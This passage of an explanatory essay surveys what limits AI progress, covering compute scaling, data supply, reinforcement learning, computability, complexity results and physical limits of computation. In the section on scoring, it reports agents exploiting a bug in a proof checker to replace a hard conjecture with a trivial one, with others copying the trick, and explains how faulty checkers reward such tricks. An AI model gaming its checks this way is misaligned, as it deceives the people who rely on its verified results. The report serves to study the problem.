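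On this index, ability has risen by roughly equal steps each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a slope equivalent to about 15 points per tenfold increase and describes the relationship as close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude. The steps can be equal on the index even though, under the scaling law, each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement than the one before, because the index stretches the top end of every test. Going from 98 to 99 percent on a benchmark counts as much as going from 50 to 67 percent. Each tenfold increase has made progress possible on harder tests, but the equal steps do not show that each increase is worth the same to anyone using the model.

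A single number also cannot show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a programming benchmark than their index value predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, notes that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation. Cunningham and colleagues report that reliable figures for training compute are scarce for models since 2024, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the straight line continues.

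### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues' estimate of roughly tenfold growth a year multiplies gains in hardware, spending and algorithms. The first two together give growth of about 3.75 times a year, slightly below the actual growth in compute for the largest training runs, which has been four to five times a year since 2010. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes algorithmic progress when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute for GPT-4, and four years of algorithmic progress at three times a year multiply that by about 80, making an increase of about 800,000 times in effective compute.

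Spending on compute was still growing fast in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023.

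Spending has the most obvious limit of the three factors. If it rose from Anthropic's current rate of almost $40 billion a year and multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would reach about $380 trillion a year after ten years, far more than the world economy now produces. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 each year, provided that neither depends on spending.

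Estimates of the third factor, algorithmic progress, differ by a factor of almost forty. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a factor of about 1.6 a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates a factor of 60, partly by giving subjective weights to different levels of capability. The next table multiplies each estimate by fourfold yearly growth in physical compute.

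| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | What it covers | Effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | Training with fixed data and model size | About 6 times |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3 times | Long-run trend, a cautious figure | About 12 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (80% range: 2 to 50) | All training, including better data | About 40 times |
| MIRI | 60 times | Reaching a level that some model has already reached | About 240 times |

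Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Better data may account for most of the progress, in which case an estimate that holds the data fixed will be low. Matching an existing model also takes much less compute than advancing beyond it. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities for 3 percent of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. A rate of 60 times a year may therefore be right for how quickly others can follow the leaders and still be a poor guide to how quickly the leaders advance.

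The factors are also not independent. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times, but the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of that. If many improvements behave this way, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from one old idea becoming more effective as computers grow. Algorithmic progress would then slow down when hardware growth does, and the estimate of 4.5 times a year with flat spending would be too high.

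### The supply of human text

Under the scaling law, a larger model cannot make up for a lack of data. If Chinchilla's developers could never get more than 1.4 trillion tokens, the error from limited data would stay at 0.075. Even an infinitely large model would then have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than that of the model in the hundredfold row of the first table, which has 700 billion parameters and is trained on 14 trillion tokens.

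The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers need twice as much text each year, but people's writing does not double annually. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Images, audio and especially video extend the supply, but people do not produce those fast enough either.

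These dates assume that developers keep using text as they do now. Cunningham and colleagues cite work arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would delay the limit. Companies have also started to buy data that the internet lacks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice tasks built for their models.

Models can write more training text, but using it naively makes later models worse. Suppose a fact appears in one text in a thousand, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes a thousand texts for its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, the successor cannot learn it, and neither can any later model that trains only on the previous one's output. Common facts survive, but rare ones gradually disappear, and later models learn earlier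 models' errors as if they were data. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated training of this kind led first to a plateau and then to degeneration.

### Practice instead of reading

Models lose rare facts when they copy outputs without selecting among them. A model can learn from its own outputs if something picks out the better ones, as game-playing programs first showed. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game of shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then looks ahead from those suggestions and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training adjusts the network to suggest the move that the search found and to predict how the game ended. The next search then starts from better suggestions and finds even better moves.

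This training used only the rules and no human games. The rules determine which moves are good, but identifying them takes a great deal of calculation, and training stores the results in the network. Here, computing power makes the system more capable without any outside data, but it cannot produce facts that neither the rules nor the data contain.

Simulations extend the method beyond board games. To train its Adaptive Agent, DeepMind had a program generate a huge number of tasks in simulated worlds and select the useful ones. With a good simulator, a faster computer produces more practice. But the agent learns how the simulated world behaves, including the simulator's mistakes.

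For language models, the corresponding method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model gets a problem with a checkable answer and writes several attempts, say 16. A verifier marks each one right or wrong. The training program then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. A model that used to need a thousand attempts at a certain kind of problem may eventually need two, so searching during training reduces the searching needed at every later use.

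The method needs problems of the right difficulty. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 contains no success 98 percent of the time, and the program has nothing to reinforce. If the model always succeeds, it has nothing to learn. Developers therefore put enormous effort into supplying problems that the model can solve only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. According to Genewein and colleagues, the training stages that follow text prediction have begun to use as much compute as text prediction itself, or more.

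How far this can go is less clear than for prediction. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the share of problems that a model solves with an S-shaped curve that approaches a ceiling:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and s sets how steep the rise is. A model that starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 80 percent and s = 1 reaches 50 percent at C_mid, about 75 percent with ten times that compute and 79 percent with a hundred times. More compute for the same training method then adds almost nothing, and the developer needs a better method or different problems.

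In practice, many developers stop training long before the gains visibly level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts in mathematics were highly reliable up to about twice the compute, while those in programming and planning varied more. By comparison, GPT-4's loss was forecast across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Returns are therefore hardest to forecast for reinforcement learning, which now drives much of the progress.

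### When nobody can score the answer

All these methods depend on a score. Computing the loss requires real text to compare with, AlphaZero requires rules that determine who won, and reinforcement learning requires a verifier. If nobody can reliably tell whether an answer is good, extra compute has no definite target to improve. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and regard it as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improving AI.

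Training a model on scores from a faulty checker can be worse than not training it on scores at all. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 1 percent of its attempts, and in another 2 percent uses a trick that the checker wrongly accepts. Training then rewards the trick twice as often as the correct solution. Repeated sampling with a faulty checker doesn't change the share of wrong answers, but training on the checker's scores increases it, and more compute increases it further.

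Even in mathematics, AI agents can exploit flaws in how their work is checked. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had a group of agents prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace the problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly copied the trick. Some objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Developers can fix a bug like this once they know about it. A score for good judgement is much harder to repair, because nobody has a correct version to compare it with.

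The problem gets worse above human level, where people can no longer supply model answers or mark the work. Genewein and colleagues see two partial remedies. AI systems could write new tests, for instance with one system setting problems for another. Or developers could use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where success is hard to fake but feedback is rare and slow.

The record of 2026 partly fits this account. AI models succeeded in mathematics and programming, but in a November test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The test used real tasks from the organisation's own work, and two of the six models lead its capabilities index. Weak scoring is one possible reason for the result. Another is that these models do not learn on the job over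 months, as a new employee does.

A task without a verifier can still give training a target if there are enough examples to imitate. No program can certify that a picture looks like a photograph, but a model can learn from real photographs. According to *Data Insights*, American adults recognised images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 percent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Imitation can bring a system up to the level of its examples, and perhaps somewhat beyond if it combines the strengths of many people. But it doesn't show the system what an essay better than any existing one would look like.

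Some judgements that seem impossible to score can also be checked later. For example, an experiment eventually shows whether a research idea works. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can, in some situations, predict better than human experts which ideas will work. AI research suits this kind of learning because an agent can try a change and quickly see the result on the same computers. Chan and colleagues expect that progress in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could advance quickly on tasks that are easy to verify while other abilities lag, though skills learned on those tasks may improve the other abilities.

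## Problems that more hardware alone does not solve

Even a perfect verifier does not help a system that never finds the right answer. For some problems, no program on any computer gives the right answer in every case. For many others, working programs exist, but the number of steps they need grows so steeply with the size of the problem that a computer a thousand times faster can handle only a slightly larger one. A better algorithm sometimes avoids this steep growth. In autumn 2026, AI systems found such an algorithm for a problem where many experts had expected none, and proved that no efficient arithmetic method exists for a different problem.

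### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. The proof begins by supposing that such a program, H, exists. Given the text of any program and an input, H would always finish and correctly print either "stops" or "runs forever".

A programmer could then use H to build a second program, D. When D receives the text of a program P, it first runs H to check whether P would stop if given its own text as input. If H prints "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops at once. Now the programmer gives D its own text. If H prints that D stops, D loops forever, and if H prints that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. The argument does not depend on speed or memory, so it applies to any computer, however powerful.

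Many questions that mathematicians care about are questions about whether a program halts. For example, a programmer can easily write a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew whether this program stops would know whether Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is true. An omniscient machine would have to say correctly whether any given program halts, and Turing proved that nothing that works like a computer can do this, whatever data it has.

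The proof does not rule out programs that are right in most cases. Engineers look for bugs with tools that can answer correctly for most of the software people write and report "don't know" for the rest. Turing also assumed unlimited memory. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states, so a program that runs without new input must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, and if it returns to one, it will loop forever. In principle, one could find out whether the program halts by watching for a repeat. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so nobody could wait for a program to go through them all.

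### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in 1931 for formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and rules that let a computer check every proof. If such a system is consistent and can express basic arithmetic, it can neither prove nor disprove some statements about whole numbers.

A version of this theorem follows quickly from Turing's result. Suppose that a formal system proved only true statements and could settle, for every program and input, whether the program stops. A computer could then go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled a given case. That computer would be running the program H, which cannot exist. Any formal system that proves only true statements therefore leaves some halting questions open. These all concern programs that run forever, because a complete record of a run is enough to prove that a program stops.

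An AI system that accepted only what Lean can prove from a fixed set of axioms would therefore miss some truths. Adding axioms would settle some open questions, but the enlarged system would still miss other truths. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds surpass machines because people can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. However, the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional claim too. To go further, a person would have to know that the system is consistent, and people make mistakes about this, as Gottlob Frege did when he published a system in 1893 that turned out to contain a contradiction.

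An AI system doesn't have to keep to one formal system. It can guess, test a conjecture on examples or try a new axiom, as mathematicians do. Gödel's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect machines to stop improving near human level.

Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, which creates a difficulty for self-improvement. Suppose an AI system required a formal proof that its successor's reasoning would never lead to a contradiction. It could not produce one if the successor reasoned from the same axioms. Engineers face the same problem with their own designs and rely on tests and partial proofs, and an AI system could do the same.

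### AIXI, an ideal that no computer can run

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, shows what a general agent could do with unlimited computing power. It has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter scale. Genewein, Hutter and colleagues treat this kind of ideal as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

AIXI deals with an unknown world in turns. On each turn it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. To choose the action, it does the following:

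1. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards.
2. It discards the programs that do not reproduce everything it has seen so far.
3. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits.
4. It works out the expected total reward of every possible course of action, using these weights, and takes the first step of the best one.

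The third step gives simpler programs more weight, in the same way as the Legg-Hutter measure. If programs of 100 and 110 bits both fit the record, the shorter one gets 1,024 times as much weight. The fourth step accounts for the fact that AIXI will learn more before it chooses again, so AIXI may use a turn to gather information.

No computer can carry out the second step in full. To check whether a program reproduces the record, AIXI needs the program's output, but some programs run forever without producing any. Identifying all of those would require solving the halting problem.

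A computable version can consider only programs of up to L bits and stop each one after t steps. The work per turn then grows as t × 2^L, so each extra bit doubles the work. If every program took only one operation, Colossus 2 at its theoretical peak could test all programs of 71 bits, roughly the length of nine characters of text, in about a second. Practical approximations must therefore give up most of their generality. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built one that learned noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker from experience.

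Even the exact AIXI would not be omniscient. Before its first observation, it has only its preference for short programs to guide it, and it must act and observe to learn which world it is in.

### Exponential search

Many problems that a computer can solve in principle would take far too long in practice. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that this matters for philosophy as well as in practice. He discusses logical omniscience, the puzzling assumption that whoever knows a set of axioms also knows everything that follows from them. But chess players who know all the rules still have to search for good moves, as AlphaZero did.

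The standard example of such a problem is 3-SAT. It consists of variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions with three options each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Checking one choice is quick, but the most obvious method tries all of them. As the textbook chapter *Satisfiability* explains, n variables have 2^n combinations of values, so each additional variable doubles the work.

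A thousand times more computing power therefore lets a machine handle only about ten more variables, because 2^10 is 1,024. The next table shows what a faster machine adds for four kinds of algorithm, starting from 2^100 steps. Colossus 2 would need about 14 years at its peak speed to perform that many operations.

| Steps needed | Largest n on the first machine | On one a thousand times faster | On one a million times faster |
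|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| 1.307^n | 259 | 285 | 310 |
| 2^(√n) | 10,000 | 12,100 | 14,400 |
| n³ | 11 billion | 108 billion | 1.1 trillion |

*Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gives the second row as the record for 3-SAT in August 2026. The third row is an illustration, since nobody has an algorithm that fast for 3-SAT. The fourth row is typical of what computer scientists call an efficient, or polynomial, algorithm, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

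In the table, a better algorithm helps far more than faster hardware. With the 1.307^n algorithm, the original machine can handle 259 variables. To handle that many by trying every combination, it would have to be 2^159 times faster. But the better algorithm's running time still grows exponentially, so faster hardware adds only 26 variables. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, wrote that after more than fifty years of research, the best algorithms for such problems "barely improve on brute force".

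The question behind this research is called P versus NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have efficient algorithms. NP is the class in which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. 3-SAT belongs to a large group of problems in NP for which an efficient algorithm for any one would give efficient algorithms for all of NP. Lance Fortnow gives another example from this group in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone with access to all of Facebook's data wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

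### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a fixed number c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Better algorithms might slow the exponential growth, as the 1.307^n record did, but they could never eliminate it.

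In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n). The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any c above zero, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps. The algorithm can also count the solutions, and it works for conditions with any fixed number of options, not just three. This also refutes a stronger hypothesis, that no algorithm could do much better than 2^n steps when the conditions are long enough.

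The fraction shrinks extremely slowly as the number of variables grows. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out the constant in front, it equals 1 for 65,536 variables, 0.75 for 2^64 and 0.5 for 2^256. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every combination on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, so on every real problem the new algorithm is slower than the one that held the record in August.

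The refutation therefore makes no practical difference to anyone who needs to solve 3-SAT. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use. The refutation matters because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer hold, although their conclusions may still be true. The algorithm also doesn't speed up some other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that it cancels the gain. The algorithm is still far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

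Researchers also passed other presumed limits on algorithms in the same month. 3SUM is the problem of finding out whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. A textbook method takes about n² steps, and researchers widely believed that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2. Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered it to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*. For a list of a billion numbers, that would save less than 2 percent of the steps, before counting any overhead.

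Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes old notes by Gasarch that help explain why so many people were wrong about the 3SUM barrier. His first reason for believing in it was that many people had tried and failed to break it, which he admitted was not mathematical evidence. Such failures are weak evidence about what a better algorithm designer could find.

The discovery did not take an exceptional amount of inference compute. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its version on 16 October with 14 million tokens and no human input. OpenAI's agents wrote about nine thousand times as many tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. These figures exclude training compute and do not show how often such attempts fail. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems earlier in October, its AI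 had solved less than 10 percent of the problems it had worked on (Fortnow, 2026, *Open No More*).

### VP ≠ VNP, a limit that will last

A month later, AI systems proved that another apparent barrier is real. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. In general, both combine every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and a 1 marks each job that a worker can do, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job.

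A table with 20 rows has 2.4 × 10^18 such products. For the determinant, the minus signs allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand operations. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the fastest known method takes about 2^n operations for a table with n rows.

In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant turned this difference into a general conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The class VP contains formulas that a computer can evaluate with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, reusing intermediate results freely. VNP also allows sums of exponentially many such terms. The determinant is in VP, and the permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, so if VP ≠ VNP, no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent. Anthropic proved the conjecture on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI proved it later the same day, both with Lean versions. Aaronson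 (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions one exception, arithmetic systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. There, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

No future hardware or AI system will produce a polynomial formula for the permanent, because none exists. But the proofs reveal little about how hard the permanent is to compute for tables of ordinary size. Anthropic's result implies that the number of operations grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). With a constant of 1, this is about three million operations for a table with 1,000 rows, which a phone could do in a moment. The best known method would need about 2^1,000 operations, and the true minimum could be anywhere between the two.

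The result also does not settle P versus NP, because real computers can do more than add and multiply the numbers in a table. They can look at single digits, compare numbers and choose what to do next. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than circuits made of logical operations, and gives an example of how they differ. A computer can test whether an arithmetic circuit computes anything other than zero by putting in random numbers and looking at the result. The corresponding question for logical circuits is as hard as 3-SAT. A quantity that is hard to compute exactly can also still be easy to approximate well. In 2004 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published an efficient randomised method that estimates the permanent of any table without negative numbers as closely as the user wants.

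Another proof, which OpenAI released a day later, concerns matrix multiplication, the basic operation of AI models. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by arithmetic takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, according to Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* in Computational Complexity (2026). The method taught in school takes n³ multiplications, so for matrices with 10,000 rows, no arithmetic method can reduce that number by more than a factor of 2,000. Designers could still avoid the limit by building models that multiply fewer or smaller matrices.

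Experts disagree about whether AI will soon settle P versus NP. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97 to 95 percent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed, then rose to 96 percent after VP ≠ VNP was proved. After the matrix multiplication result, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* of feeling for the first time that a proof "is not far". Fortnow does not expect to live to see one "by man or machine", for a serious technical reason: a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, and the new results provide no technique for that. But expert intuition about which theorems are out of reach did badly in 2026. Aaronson had not expected a lower bound for matrix multiplication to be much easier than P ≠ NP, and Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years.

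### Does complexity put a ceiling on AI?

Some sceptics have concluded from results of this kind that AI can't become much more capable than people. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out their reasoning and then argues against it. The sceptics' argument is that most tasks requiring intelligence are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. This brings it only slightly larger rewards, which have small effects in the long run. AI would therefore change little, however powerful its computers.

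The essay takes a numerical version from the writer Ramez Naam. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as that team, which is about 70 percent of the machine's own level. Branwen objects that the machine could copy itself and reach 100 percent with almost no effort. The example also holds resources fixed. Even if difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, four times the effort produces a mind twice as intelligent. Complexity theory does not supply the exponent, so how fast the difficulty of AI research rises has to be measured.

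Branwen's main reply is that a problem can be very hard in the worst case but manageable in most cases people care about. Programs routinely solve large 3-SAT problems to check software and to design plans. The shortest-tour problem is in the same group as 3-SAT, yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. Hard instances exist, but delivery companies rarely encounter them because real roads and addresses have patterns that a good algorithm can use.

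An agent can also accept an answer slightly worse than the best. By 2007, according to Branwen, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. Removing that last fraction of a percent may take more computing than all the earlier progress, and would make little difference to most travellers.

A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, included in OpenAI's October 2026 release, limits Branwen's case. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof means that for a whole group of problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than those from today's standard methods is as hard as solving 3-SAT. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8 percent of the optimum,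 and if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. This limit again concerns the worst case, and the method often does much better on ordinary networks, but nobody can promise that a good approximation will always be available for problems of this kind.

The third reply is that slightly better performance can bring much larger rewards, because the better player in a contest may take nearly everything. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen, at a peak rating of 2,882, with the 2016 chess program Komodo, rated 3,358. The program would win about 94 percent of single games and, leaving draws aside, 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Chess and Go become enormously hard as the board grows, and no machine has solved either, but computers only had to play better than people. This reply works for wars, markets and elections, where rivals compete for the same prize, but less well for tasks with no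 opponent. For example, a delivery route that is 0.05 percent shorter saves only 0.05 percent of the distance.

Branwen also compares humans with cats. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons and, by Branwen's reckoning, less than 113 times the intelligence, so extra neurons have brought diminishing returns. Humans still came to control most of the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure of ability, and language and accumulated culture explain much of that control, but the example shows that diminishing returns on one scale can accompany enormous consequences on another.

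The same complexity theorems apply to human brains, which are slower and have worse algorithms for many of these problems, so complexity does not hold AI near the human level. It rules out a machine that solves every problem exactly, and it makes extra hardware a poor substitute for a better method wherever the search is exponential. The limits matter most when somebody has chosen a problem because it is hard. Fortnow sees few remaining practical uses for an efficient solution to NP problems, except breaking codes. Colossus 2 would need nearly four billion years to try every key of a 128-bit cipher with no weakness, even at one key per operation. Branwen notes that intelligence agencies rarely attack encryption that way, and instead intercept computers in the post, exploit bugs and steal the keys.

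## Physical limits on computers

Complexity theory deals with the number of steps a problem takes. Physics limits how many steps a machine can carry out each second, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can work together. Some of these limits apply to any computer, including designs not yet invented. Engineers run into other obstacles much sooner, such as the energy it takes to move data, the electricity supply and the years it takes to build a chip factory.

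### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer gives off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 kelvins), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two different states become the same one. The basic laws of motion never merge states, so anyone who knew the exact present state of everything could calculate the past. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the erased information must therefore go somewhere else, such as the random motion of nearby molecules. This raises their entropy, or disorder, by at least k ln 2, so erasing a bit at temperature T produces at least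 kT ln 2 of heat. Cooling the computer reduces the energy needed per bit, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

A machine that draws one gigawatt uses 10⁹ joules a second, so it could erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from the organisation Forethought, assumes that one operation on eight-bit numbers erases about ten bits. The operation takes in two numbers and returns one, which loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. On that assumption, the machine could perform at most 3.5 × 10²⁸ operations a second. Colossus 2 draws about 1.2 gigawatts and has a theoretical peak of 2.9 × 10²¹ operations a second. Each of its operations therefore uses about as much energy as an ideal machine would need to erase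 150 million bits.

Some of this gap comes from the need for reliability. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably. Running ordinary memory more slowly does not close the gap either. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports measurements on silicon cells that used more than the minimum even with effectively unlimited time for each erasure.

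### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. But engineers can replace it with a gate that takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the first two, which are unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

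In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation with reversible steps of this kind. The machine works out the answer, copies it, then runs the calculation backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), classical physics sets no known minimum on the energy such a computation uses.

Making a computation reversible roughly doubles the number of steps and requires memory for intermediate results. The circuits are also slow, because they have to change state gradually to recover the energy they use. Any real machine also makes errors, and Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, call error correction indispensable to computing. Discarding each error releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. Engineers have built small reversible circuits that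 give off much less heat than ordinary ones, so Landauer's limit may not be the final limit on efficiency, but a reversible computer would still use some energy.

### Bremermann's limit on speed

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no machine or living thing can process more than mc²/h bits per second, where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. This is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. Bremermann reasoned that a computer can use at most mc² of energy to represent information. In quantum mechanics, a measurement lasting time t can only distinguish energies that differ by at least about h/t, so each signal needs more energy when signals are faster.

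By this estimate, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process fewer than 10⁹³ bits. That is about 2³⁰⁹, so the computer could not try every combination of values for 310 variables in a 3-SAT problem. Bremermann concluded that the "sheer speed" of future supercomputers would not overcome the difficulties in pattern recognition and theorem proving. Computers have since become good at both, using methods that avoid exhaustive search.

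Lloyd calculates a similar figure from a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A quantum system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a clearly different state, which would allow a one-kilogram computer 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach that speed, the computer would have to turn all its mass into energy, at a temperature of about 600 million degrees. Removing its errors alone could take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit in each atomic nucleus, and calculates 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That is still more than a billion billion times the peak of Colossus 2, although operations on single bits are simpler than Colossus 2's. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that present computers are so far below the limit partly because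 each logic gate moves millions of electrons.

Bremermann's conjecture is less secure than Landauer's limit. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) describes quantum computers whose speed can grow without bound relative to their energy. The state of such a computer is spread over many steps of the calculation at once, and it passes through only a few clearly different states however many steps there are. But the computer needs an extra quantum bit for each step, so longer calculations need more memory. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit speed, and that a limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals travel.

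### The Bekenstein bound on memory

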